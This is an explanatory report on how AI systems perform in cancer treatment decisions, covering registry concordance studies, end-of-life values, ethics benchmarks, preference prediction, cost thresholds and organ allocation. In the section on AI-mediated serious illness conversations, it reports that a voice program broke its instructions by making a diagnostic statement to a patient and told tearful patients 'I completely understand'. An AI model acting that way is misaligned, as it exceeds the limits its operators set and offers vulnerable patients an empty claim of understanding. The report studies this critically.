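The E-value is a standard measure of how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. For the weighted ratio of 1.513 in stage C, the factor would have to double the risk of death and be twice as common among the matched patients, beyond everything the researchers had adjusted for. For stage A, a hidden factor with a strength of about 1.5 would be enough. The degree of portal vein blockage could plausibly be such a factor, because a tumour blocking the main portal vein is far more dangerous than one in a small branch, and the degree of blockage also influences whether doctors attempt TACE.

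The researchers also repeated the analysis using only patients who had survived for a year, and the pattern persisted. This restriction reduces the influence of people who died before treatment could help, but the survivors still differed in how sick they were. It also excludes a large share of stage C patients, whose median survival was 10.5 months in the later group studied by Kim and colleagues.

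Direct evidence shows that such corrections often fall short. Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, used a large American registry to imitate 141 randomised cancer trials. With weighting, the registry's hazard ratio fell within the trial's margin of error for 64% of them. For 59 of the 92 trials that had found no significant difference in survival, the registry showed one. The American registry did not record patients' general fitness, which the Korean one does, so the Korean analysis may be more reliable. But its small p-values are little reassurance, because a large registry makes even a modest bias statistically significant.

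### When doctors should depart from the guideline

In early disease, some of the doctors' apparent departures from the guideline were consistent with it. Reig and colleagues advise doctors to move to a treatment meant for a later stage when the patient's condition rules out the first choice. A doctor who gave TACE to a stage A patient because the liver was too weak for surgery was following advice that a model contradicted if it still recommended surgery.

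In advanced disease the doctors moved the other way, towards more aggressive local treatment, and the evidence for this is mixed. Kim and colleagues compared local treatments with sorafenib in 1,326 stage C patients who had good liver function. Local treatment was associated with a 23% lower death rate using ordinary adjustment (hazard ratio 0.769) and a 63% lower rate using weighting (hazard ratio 0.370), and both methods are standard. Only 107 of the patients had received sorafenib, and the local treatments included surgery, which doctors reserve for the fittest patients.

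Other evidence favours sorafenib. The *Report from the Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference Virtual Education Series* cites a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which patients with portal vein invasion lived longer on sorafenib than after TACE. *Expanding Indications for Liver Transplantation* reports that TACE alone was no better than sorafenib in such patients, but that TACE combined with radiotherapy worked best. A Korean doctor may therefore have been right to give local treatment to a patient with good liver function and limited invasion, but the case for TACE alone is weak.

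One patient's outcome can't show whether a departure from the guideline was justified, because a good decision can end badly. That depends on whether the doctor had a reason that the guideline did not allow for, and some evidence that the alternative suits patients of that kind. The registry records treatments but not the reasons for them, so it doesn't show whether a doctor advised against surgery or the patient refused it. *Geriatric Assessment–Based Stratification to Evaluate Treatment Intensity, Quality of Life, and Survival* describes a study of older patients with bowel cancer that will record the main reason for each treatment choice when it is made. Liver cancer registries could do the same.

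The BCLC guideline has moved away from a single treatment for each stage. *BCLC strategy for prognosis prediction and treatment recommendations* (Reig, Sanduzzi-Zamparelli and colleagues, 2026) advises doctors to match the options to the patient's other illnesses, values and goals, and to what is feasible. Clínic Barcelona's *BCLC 2025 guidelines introduce a new model to personalize liver cancer treatment* says that in many cases no option is clearly superior. A model that must name one treatment from a row of a spreadsheet cannot indicate this.

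### Survival estimates for a newer model

Developers can also use survival estimates to make a model's advice look good. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a liver cancer model, HCC-STAR, and tested it on patients from 12 Chinese hospitals. They estimate that median survival would be 51 months if patients followed its recommendations, compared with 29 months under BCLC and 32 under the Chinese guideline.

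When a patient had not received the recommended treatment, the researchers filled in the survival time of a randomly chosen patient who had. This introduces confounding by indication. If a program recommended surgery for everyone, including people too ill to survive it, the method would credit the program with the survival of patients whom surgeons had considered fit for an operation, and the program would probably appear to beat the guidelines. HCC-STAR's advice may well be good, since it did better than less experienced doctors on 60 test cases, but the 51-month estimate adds little evidence that it is. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the confounding and describe the estimate as hypothesis-generating.

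### What a trial would need

Only random assignment would balance unrecorded factors. The simplest trial would assign patients to a tumour board working alone or to one that also sees the AI's advice, and compare survival. However, the advice would change treatment for only some patients, which would dilute any benefit across the whole group.

If the model's choice cut the death rate by 20% in the patients whose treatment it changed, a trial of those patients alone would need about 630 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the advice changed treatment for one patient in ten and the trial included everyone, the average effect would be about a tenth as large, so the trial would need about 63,000 deaths.

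A more practical trial would run the model on every patient but randomise only those for whom it disagreed with the board. Independent specialists would first have to confirm that both plans were reasonable, and the patient would have to be willing to accept either. The model would need the scan reports and details of the patient's other illnesses, so that it did not fail for lack of information the board had. The board would have to record its plan and reasons before seeing the model's answer. Researchers would then compare the groups as assigned, on quality of life and liver failure as well as deaths.

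Such a trial would also have to use current treatments. By 2021, Reig and colleagues already recommended atezolizumab plus bevacizumab ahead of sorafenib for stage C, because patients live longer on the combination. Few people in the Korean registry could have received it, so even a perfect analysis of their survival would not show whether local treatment is better than the drugs doctors now use.

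## Decisions near the end of life

Even if a trial proved which treatment extends life, a patient would still have to decide whether to accept it. Suppose the invented woman with pancreatic cancer had her chemotherapy and her operation, but the cancer has since spread to her liver and grown despite a second combination of drugs. Her doctors could try a third combination, or she could choose hospice care, which focuses on comfort and usually means giving up treatment aimed at the cancer.

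### Facts and values

Some of her questions are factual, such as how likely the drugs are to shrink the tumours, how much time they might add, and how much of that time she would spend in hospital. An AI system may be able to estimate these as well as her doctors can. Other questions depend on what matters to her. She may want to live until a grandchild's birth in the spring, or she may dread dying on a ward.

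A treatment recommendation depends on both the medical facts and the patient's values, which makes the two easy to confuse. Suppose a patient would live five months on average with more chemotherapy and four months in hospice. If a month on chemotherapy is worth 60% of a healthy month to her and a month in hospice 80%, chemotherapy gives her the equivalent of 3.0 healthy months and hospice 3.2. If she minds the side effects less and values a month on chemotherapy at 70%, chemotherapy gives her 3.5 and becomes the better choice, even though the medical facts are the same.

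Her decision is value-laden, meaning that the choice between medically reasonable options depends on what she cares about. If a model recommends chemotherapy without information about how she feels, its recommendation is in effect based on a guess at the 70%.

### The last months of American patients

*Contemporary Patterns of End-of-Life Care Among Medicare Beneficiaries With Advanced Cancer* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers 33,744 Americans aged 66 or older who died of breast, prostate, pancreatic or lung cancer between 2014 and 2019. All had cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. In the last month of life, 45.0% had at least one sign of potentially aggressive care: repeated emergency visits or hospital stays, intensive care, death in hospital, cancer drugs in the last two weeks, or entry to hospice less than three days before death.

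| Patients receiving each service, per 100 patient-months | Six months before death | Month of death |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 53.7 | 22.0 |
| Hospital admission | 14.0 | 46.2 |
| Hospice | 6.6 | 73.5 |
| Palliative care outside hospice | 2.6 | 26.1 |
| Advance care planning | 1.7 | 12.8 |

Advance care planning is a conversation about what the patient would want if she became sicker. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has paid doctors for it since 2016.

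The 45% can't be read as a rate of mistakes, because insurance claims don't record what patients wanted, and some of them surely wanted everything tried. The study also looked only at patients who had died, and their doctors could not have known when that would happen. The same drugs given to a patient who lived another two years would not count as treatment in the final month. The low figures for planning are harder to excuse, though some doctors may have discussed it with patients without billing for it.

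These figures are another reason to distrust concordance as a measure of AI advice, because a model that matched these doctors' decisions in every case would also match them in the cases where nobody had asked the patient.

### VALUEPRISM

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the values behind such advice. Their test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 written dilemmas, each with two options that physicians had accepted as medically reasonable. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want doctors to continue intensive care, and the alternative is to remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. The cases range from psychiatry to organ transplants, so the results may not apply exactly to cancer.

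The test uses four principles that are standard in medical ethics:

- Autonomy means respecting the patient's wishes.
- Beneficence means acting in the patient's best interest.
- Nonmaleficence means avoiding foreseeable harm.
- Justice means treating patients fairly relative to one another, which matters most when treatment is scarce.

The principles are not ranked. If the woman with pancreatic cancer asks for a third drug combination that will probably make her sicker, autonomy favours giving it and nonmaleficence favours refusing.

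GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas. Physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest. Each option is labeled +1 for every principle it promotes, −1 for every principle it violates and 0 for the rest. Twenty-five American physicians then answered every case once, and 12 models answered every case ten times, all without seeing the labels.

Chandak and colleagues infer priorities from the choices with a logistic regression:

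log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Each Δ is option 1's label for a principle minus option 2's, so it runs from −2 to +2. The weights w are what the regression estimates, and a large weight means that the decision-maker tends to pick whichever option serves that principle. A second formula turns the four weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of principle v = exp(w_v / 0.262) / (sum of exp(w / 0.262) over all four principles)

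The constant 0.262 is the value that best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

One of the cases is a psychiatric emergency in which the doctor can hold the patient involuntarily or discharge them. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that discharge does exactly the reverse, so that every difference is 2. The published shares then give the following sums, with autonomy's weight set to zero because only the gaps between weights matter in this case:

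| Principle | Δ for the hold | Physicians' weight | Product | GPT-5.2's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −0.111 | −0.222 | 0.630 | 1.260 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | −0.284 | −0.568 | 0.179 | 0.358 |
| Justice | −2 | −0.320 | 0.640 | 0.221 | −0.442 |
| Log-odds | | | −0.150 | | 1.176 |

Log-odds of −0.150 correspond to a probability of 46%, and log-odds of 1.176 to 76%. Based on their priorities, the physicians would therefore split almost evenly, while GPT-5.2 would clearly favour the hold. The 76% describes the model's choices across all 50 cases, but it is a poor predictor for any single case, where the model usually gives the same answer every time.

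The shares for some of the models differ widely:

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

These profiles are rough. When eight physicians relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed on 59% of labels on average. With the new labels, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top priority. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians was more stable.

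### One model for many patients

In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. By contrast, when asked repeatedly, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and the few cases where its answers varied more did not coincide with those that divided the physicians. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one option in 99% of replies.

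Consistency isn't a fault in itself. The study asked each physician only once, and a physician who faced the same case ten times might be just as consistent. Most of the models' explanations also discussed values on both sides, so a reader would see a balanced argument followed by a recommendation that hardly ever varied.

Eight of the 12 models were as close to the pooled physician profile as 95% of individual physicians were. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, were further away, and a second statistical method flagged four more models as probable outliers. This comparison measures the size of the differences but not their direction, so it can miss cases where the models all differ from physicians in the same way. All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less weight than any of the 25 physicians. If the labels are sound, the models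 tend to give the patient's wishes too little weight by these doctors' standards.

A model whose recommendations fall well within the range of physicians' recommendations can still narrow patients' choices if everyone uses it. Suppose doctors split 55 to 45 on whether to recommend more chemotherapy, and 1,000 patients each ask one doctor. About 550 patients will hear one recommendation and 450 the other, and a patient who asks a second doctor has a 49.5% chance of hearing a different one. If all 1,000 ask the same model instead, they will probably all get the same recommendation, and will probably get it again if they ask the model a second time.

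The variety among doctors is not obviously good for patients, since the advice they get depends on which doctor they see. A better adviser would vary its recommendation with the patient's values. Chandak and colleagues tested something close to this on three models by reversing one value-related phrase in a case, such as which treatment the patient preferred. The recommendation changed in 23% of trials, compared with 3% when the case stayed the same. Some of the unchanged answers may be reasonable, because the other values in the case still applied. But a patient who states a clear preference would hope for it to change the recommendation more often.

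Updates can also change the advice. In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave autonomy 12.0%, about twice as much as GPT-5.2, and its usual recommendation differed in 6 of the 50 cases. Installing the update would have changed a hospital's advice in those cases without anyone there deciding to change it.

A hospital's choice of AI model can affect the ethical advice it gets. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, put 60 short dilemmas to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pairs of models gave the same yes-or-no answer 79% of the time on average (kappa 0.55). Only a third of the dilemmas concerned clinical practice, and the study had no right answers to score against, so it doesn't show which model a hospital should choose.

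### Predicting death to start a conversation

AI can also help with decisions that depend on a patient's values by prompting doctors to raise them in time. A program estimates which patients are likely to die within months and reminds doctors to ask those patients about their goals. Christopher Manz, Ravi Parikh and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania, published in 2020. Doctors received lists of their high-risk patients, text reminders, and figures comparing them with other doctors. The share of high-risk patients' visits that included a documented conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. A later analysis of the trial found that fewer high-risk patients received cancer drugs shortly before death, 7.5% compared with 10.4%, but hospice use did not change.

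The trial tested the predictions and the reminders together, so the reminders alone might have caused much of the effect. Clinicians still documented no conversation at most visits with high-risk patients.

Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, interviewed 19 doctors, nurses and social workers about a similar program before its introduction. ALERT predicts death within six months for patients with advanced solid tumours. Many welcomed it. One social worker said that oncologists who had grown close to a patient were often too optimistic, and that an outside estimate might temper this. Another described Chinese immigrant patients who wanted to know how long they had so they could prepare their funerals properly. A nurse practitioner recalled a surgeon who planned to amputate a dying man's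 limb, and thought that a warning in the record might have prompted a call to the oncologist first.

They worried about whether the prediction would stay accurate as treatments improve, about overreliance on it, and about the distress it could cause. One oncologist, who had seen patients gradually come to terms with their decline, said, "I don't want to disturb the peace." That objection would apply even if the prediction were perfect, because some patients don't want to know.

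How accurate a prediction must be depends on its use. Suppose a program flags 150 patients as likely to die within six months, and 60 of them do. If the flag prompts a conversation about end-of-life care, the other 90 have that conversation early, which may be upsetting but could still be useful. If a hospital used the flag to withhold chemotherapy, those 90 would lose treatment they might have wanted.

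Few such programs have reached patients. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies up to February 2026, 51 of which predicted death or survival. Only 21 of the 121 had tested a program prospectively or in clinical use, and 105 did not address whether the program worked equally well for different groups of people. This omission matters for ALERT, whose developers hope to help minority patients in particular. Most of these patients die without a documented conversation about their goals.

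Language models are not an easy way to improve the predictions. *HemaGuide*, the blood cancer system, looks up similar patients when no guideline applies. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) tested the same approach for prognosis on American hospital records and reports that the extra cases made the models predict death less often, but not more accurately.

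### Patients who can no longer speak

A conversation may come too late. If the woman with pancreatic cancer develops a severe infection and loses consciousness, a relative will usually have to decide for her. The relative is supposed to choose what she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Relatives guess wrong in about a third of cases, according to a review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*.

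*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler to survey large numbers of people about hypothetical medical situations and record characteristics such as their age, education and religion. A statistical model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a program that predicts patients' preferences, built using survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, which Starke and colleagues consider as good as or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. How impressive this is depends on how varied the answers were. If 65% of people refuse a treatment, a program that predicts refusal for everyone is right 65% of the time. People may also choose differently when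 they are actually ill than they do in a survey.

Critics of Rid and Wendler objected that a prediction from group statistics does not respect the individual, even when it is correct. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalized predictor in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would fine-tune an LLM on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and interviews to estimate what that patient would say. Earp and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype by April 2026.

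The proposal drew more than 15 published responses. Many critics doubted that LLMs are reliable enough, since a change of wording can change the answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies that relatives are unreliable too, and that only experiments can settle which is better. It accepts that nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of an unconscious person, so it proposes testing the program on people who can still answer and comparing its predictions with their relatives' guesses.

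Others objected that people show an edited version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people also do this when they talk to their doctors about future care, and that patients could choose in advance which data to include. Some critics argued that a program that doesn't understand a patient's reasons can't respect his autonomy. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a patient would refuse treatment if he were in a coma, even if nobody knows why. This seems right for a clear and stable preference, but it is less convincing for a situation he never imagined, because his reasons would then be the best guide to what he would want.

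Marchegiani (2026) makes a more basic objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's messages include a relevant statement, the family should read the statement itself, with its date and context. Training the model discards that context, so a joke from 15 years ago may count as much as a serious letter from last month. If there is no such statement, the model draws on patterns from its general training text to produce an answer that still sounds like the patient. The family can't tell whether an answer is based on the patient's own statements or on those general patterns. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements and show them word for word, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

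The argument overlooks that much of the evidence about a patient is only indirectly relevant. The woman may never have mentioned a ventilator but may have written dozens of messages about hating to depend on others. A model could combine many such weak clues. A search tool could also find them, but the family would then have to weigh them at a terrible moment. The search tool still seems the safer design, because a relative who knows that a remark was a joke can discount it. It would need testing too, since which messages it shows could sway the family.

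Another suggestion, from Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, is to have the program draft an advance directive, a written record of the patient's wishes, while she is still well enough to correct it. This avoids much of the problem, and there is usually time to do it, because people with advanced cancer can often speak for themselves for months. But their wishes may change as the illness does. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents for advance care planning, includes scenarios with one person who feels mostly well after learning that the cancer is incurable and another left bedbound by a last round of chemotherapy. Someone could reasonably want resuscitation in the first situation and refuse it in the second.

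Software can also be used to interview patients about their wishes. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) used a voice program to ask 55 older patients in an emergency department five questions, including what would matter most to them if time became short. Nine of the patients had metastatic cancer. Forty-nine patients finished the conversation, which took four and a half minutes on average. They rated how well the program had heard and understood them at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.49 for their doctors, a difference that could be due to chance.

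The program also broke its instructions by making a diagnostic statement to one patient, and it told some tearful patients "I completely understand." The study did not examine whether anyone's treatment changed as a result. But these patients stated their own wishes, so nobody had to predict them.

### Tests on stopping cancer treatment

Few studies have directly tested whether LLMs give good advice on stopping cancer treatment. The closest recent one is a German trial, reported in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, that compared two models with a tumor board on whether treatment should be curative or palliative for 17 patients. Gemma-3-12b agreed with the board for 16 patients and gpt-oss-20b for 10. With so few patients, gpt-oss-20b's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 33% to 82%. Palliative treatment also often includes chemotherapy, so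 a model could agree with the board and still recommend chemotherapy to a patient who would rather stop treatment.

In the Korean liver cancer registry, ChatGPT and the doctors disagreed in both directions about who should receive only supportive care. The records do not include what these patients wanted, so we cannot tell from them who was right.

In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) studied how to explain such decisions. They asked 45 people to rate answers to questions from patients and families in three invented intensive-care cases, one of them involving a patient with cancer. Health professionals gave a median empathy score of 3.2 out of 5 both to answers that doctors wrote alone and to ChatGPT's answers, and 4.3 to ChatGPT drafts that doctors had revised. The second round of work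 may explain the higher score, because nobody revised the answers that doctors wrote alone. More empathetic explanations also don't improve the decisions being explained.

A direct test could use several versions of the same patient, who in some wants as much time as possible and in others wants to be at home and free of nausea. Researchers would separately vary how likely the next drug was to help. When taking or declining the drug would both be reasonable, a good adviser should change its recommendation as her wishes change. If the drug is almost certain to fail, it should tell her so whatever she hopes for. Another version would leave out her wishes, and the adviser should then ask about them.

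## Decisions about cost and scarce treatment

The woman with pancreatic cancer can choose only treatments that somebody will pay for and her hospital can obtain. In a public health system, officials have usually decided what to pay for long before she falls ill, and money they spend on one group of patients is not available for another.

### What a year of good health may cost

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service (NHS). It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year at 70% of full health as 0.7. The comparison of chemotherapy with hospice also weighted time by its quality, but NICE has to use averages instead of the woman's own valuation.

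Suppose a new cancer drug extends average survival from one year to two, with somewhat worse side effects than the standard treatment:

| | Standard treatment | New drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average survival | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| Quality of life | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| QALYs | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Cost per patient | £4,800 | £24,000 | £19,200 |

cost per QALY = extra cost / extra QALYs = £19,200 / 0.60 = £32,000

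NICE compares this figure with a threshold range. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* reports that the standard range rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 on 1 April 2026. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a drug should cost less per QALY than the lower figure. If the cost falls between the two figures, the committee also considers factors such as uncertainty and how innovative the drug is. Above the upper figure, the drug does not count as cost-effective.

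The hypothetical drug costs £32,000 per QALY, so the committee would have rejected it in March 2026 but could have approved it from April. A language model that had learned the range used before April would still reject it. The manufacturer could also cut the price by £4,200, which would lower the cost per QALY to £25,000.

The NHS has a threshold because it could spend the money on something else. If other services produce a QALY for £20,000, the £19,200 would buy 0.96 QALYs there, compared with 0.60 from the drug. Approving the drug would then help patients with this cancer but reduce the health of the population as a whole.

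The threshold is also a political choice. NICE argues that an elected government should decide overall spending in a tax-funded service. In *Prescription Drugs*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Baroness Merron (2026) describes the increase as part of a trade deal with the United States. NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the higher range to add three to five. It can make an exception for ultra-rare diseases and accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies find it hard to develop and test drugs for so few patients.

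### When the best treatment is out of reach

Many poorer countries do not formally assess cost-effectiveness, according to *Analysis of 2023 World Health Organization cancer Essential Medicines List*. One substitute is the WHO list itself, for which an expert committee chooses the medicines that matter most to a population, taking account of benefit, safety, cost and availability.

Another substitute is a tiered guideline, which gives different advice for different levels of resources. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Harmonized Guidelines for Sub-Saharan Africa* describes a set that covers more than 40 types of cancer and marks each tier with a colour. ASCO also writes tiered guidelines, and its *Geriatric Assessment* advises clinicians to follow the highest tier that their resources allow. A hospital with a radiotherapy machine but no immunotherapy could therefore follow advice that includes radiotherapy.

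Experts can find it hard to agree on cancer care when resources are scarce. In *Global consensus for the screening, diagnosis, staging, treatment, and surveillance*, experts considered 72 questions about ovarian cancer care under severe shortages. They reached consensus on 10 and a majority view on another 26, but had no majority view on the remaining half.

A treatment that works best in trials can be the wrong one for a family that has to pay for it. Suppose an older drug combination cures 50% of patients and a newer one cures 60%, but only one family in three can afford the full course of the newer one. The others run out of money partway, which leaves the patient with a 30% chance of cure. If every family tries the newer combination, it cures 60% of one-third and 30% of two-thirds, or 40% overall. The older combination would cure more people and leave fewer families in debt. Choosing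 a drug that the hospital does not stock can do similar harm, because the cancer may grow while the patient waits for it.

A model that recommends only the newer combination would agree with a rich country's guidelines, but the treatment may not be covered elsewhere. In Korea, the national insurer did not cover some of Watson for Oncology's recommendations. McNamara and colleagues cite a Chinese review in which economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement with Watson.

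### AI advice in India, Romania and East Africa

Researchers at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India, compared ChatGPT with its tumour board on 106 cases covering 21 tumour sites. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-4 or GPT-5, fully agreed with the board on the main question in 54.7% of cases, partly agreed in 33% and disagreed in 12.3%. On a scale from 0 to 2, agreement averaged 1.74 for the aim of treatment, 1.68 for radiotherapy and 1.55 for surgery, but only 1.40 for drugs and 1.39 for diagnostic tests.

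Cost could explain some of the lower agreement on drugs and tests, since Indian patients may not be able to afford what an international guideline recommends. But doctors also have more drugs and tests to choose from, so a model has more chances to differ from them. The reported scores do not separate these explanations. Where ChatGPT and the board partly agreed, assessors preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 21 cases and the board's in 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

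In a Romanian study, *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer* (Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended treatment for 27 patients from summaries that included a field for local access and reimbursement. Two specialists then rated the models' recommendations and the treatments the patients had actually received, without knowing which was which. The first specialist gave the actual treatments an average of 4.52 out of 5 and the models averages of 4.37 to 4.48. The only recommendation that both specialists flagged as potentially unsafe was a treatment the patient had received.

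The models did well here, but the study does not show whether they used the information about access, because every summary included it and there was no version without it for comparison. The specialists also judged the answers against American and European guidelines, so an answer recommending an unaffordable drug could have received full marks.

The evidence on what models do without local information is mixed and comes from outside oncology. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), models read Ugandan patients' notes and predicted which epilepsy drugs local doctors had prescribed. Neurologists who reviewed the models' reasoning attributed the errors to Western prescribing habits. The models did better when the prompt included lessons from earlier mistakes on local cases. But the study scored them on agreement with local prescriptions, so a model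 could also have scored well by copying any poor prescribing habits among local doctors.

By contrast, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that in Kenyan primary care, an off-the-shelf model gave advice that largely suited local conditions, at a cost of about half a US cent per patient. This result may not apply to cancer, because primary care relies mostly on cheap, widely available drugs.

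A direct test would give a model the same patient several times and change only her insurance, her income or the hospital's drug supply. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* uses this design for patients with complaints such as chest pain and cough. In a cancer version, a change in the recommendation would not always indicate bias. Suggesting an affordable drug to a woman without insurance may help her, but if the model never mentions the better drug, she loses the chance to look for funding for it. The test would therefore need to check whether the model names both treatments and explains why it recommends one over the other.

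### Korean payment rules

Models can do fairly well when given explicit payment rules. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) gave six models the Korean national insurer's rules for 74 drug regimens used in cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. For each regimen, they invented one patient who met every condition, another who failed at least one condition, and a third whose record lacked a necessary fact.

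For example, the insurer pays for topotecan given alone for cervical cancer if the cancer has come back and the drug is the second-line treatment. A patient with recurrent cancer who would receive it as first-line treatment is not eligible. If the record does not mention the line of treatment, the right answer is that the patient's eligibility is not yet known.

| Right answer | Cases correct, lowest to highest model |
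|---|---|
| Eligible | 93.2% to 98.6% |
| Not eligible | 86.5% to 97.3% |
| Cannot tell | 44.6% to 70.3% |

When the models got an incomplete case wrong, they nearly always treated the missing fact as favourable. The six models together called 188 of the 444 incomplete cases eligible and only 8 ineligible. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and GPT-5.4 worst. Telling the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

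This kind of error looks generous to patients, but the Korean insurer reviews claims after treatment, so a hospital that trusted the model could give an expensive drug and then not be paid for it. The cases were tidier than real records, because each incomplete case lacked only one or two facts and the rest were already in structured form.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

A shortage can also force doctors to choose between two patients. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put such choices to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and compared their answers with people's answers from earlier studies. The study concerns organs, which differ from cancer drugs because a single kidney can go to only one person, while a health system can usually buy more of a drug if it spends less elsewhere. The closest parallel in cancer is a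 hospital that has run short of a drug and must decide who gets the remaining doses.

Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney and would probably die within a year without it. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their choices were less consistent on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer.

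Answers also varied more among people than across one model's repeated responses. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers, whereas eight of the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2%. Like VALUEPRISM, the study compares many people with repeated answers from one model. Dickerson and colleagues defend this by arguing that a hospital would probably consult a single model repeatedly.

The second experiment combined age, drinking and general health into eight types of patient and compared every pair. The 289 human participants usually put age first, but they made exceptions. Some models followed one attribute rigidly:

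- DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 always favoured a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, even if the younger patient had five drinks a day and a history of skin cancer and the older one was healthy and rarely drank.
- Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker, even a 70-year-old with a history of skin cancer over a healthy 30-year-old.

Other models' priorities depended on how the researchers ran the test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave drinking more weight than age when earlier questions stayed in the chat, but put age first when each question started a new chat. So a hospital using such a model could change who receives treatment by changing a software setting.

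In the third experiment, the models' choices matched people's when one patient was better placed on every attribute, but often differed when the attributes conflicted. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. The people's choices were not necessarily right, since a majority can be prejudiced and most of the participants came from Western, educated and relatively rich populations. But a hospital that used one of these models would adopt the model's weighting of these attributes without having debated it.

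The researchers also added the option "Flip a coin". People used it in nearly all the scenarios, while most models hardly ever did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but much less than people did. Replacing it with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" had little effect on most models. Declining to choose is reasonable here, because a lottery is one fair way to decide between people with equal claims.

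Training on human decisions helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 76.7% when it had to choose a patient. When the trained models could flip a coin instead, over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had not chosen one. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that people can inspect, scored 77.6% on the same forced choices, so the language model had no advantage in accuracy.

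### An insurer's algorithm in court

American insurers often decide case by case what to cover, and UnitedHealth's use of AI has led to a long lawsuit. The families of two patients who had died sued the company in 2023. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the case is about post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay. It does not concern cancer drugs.

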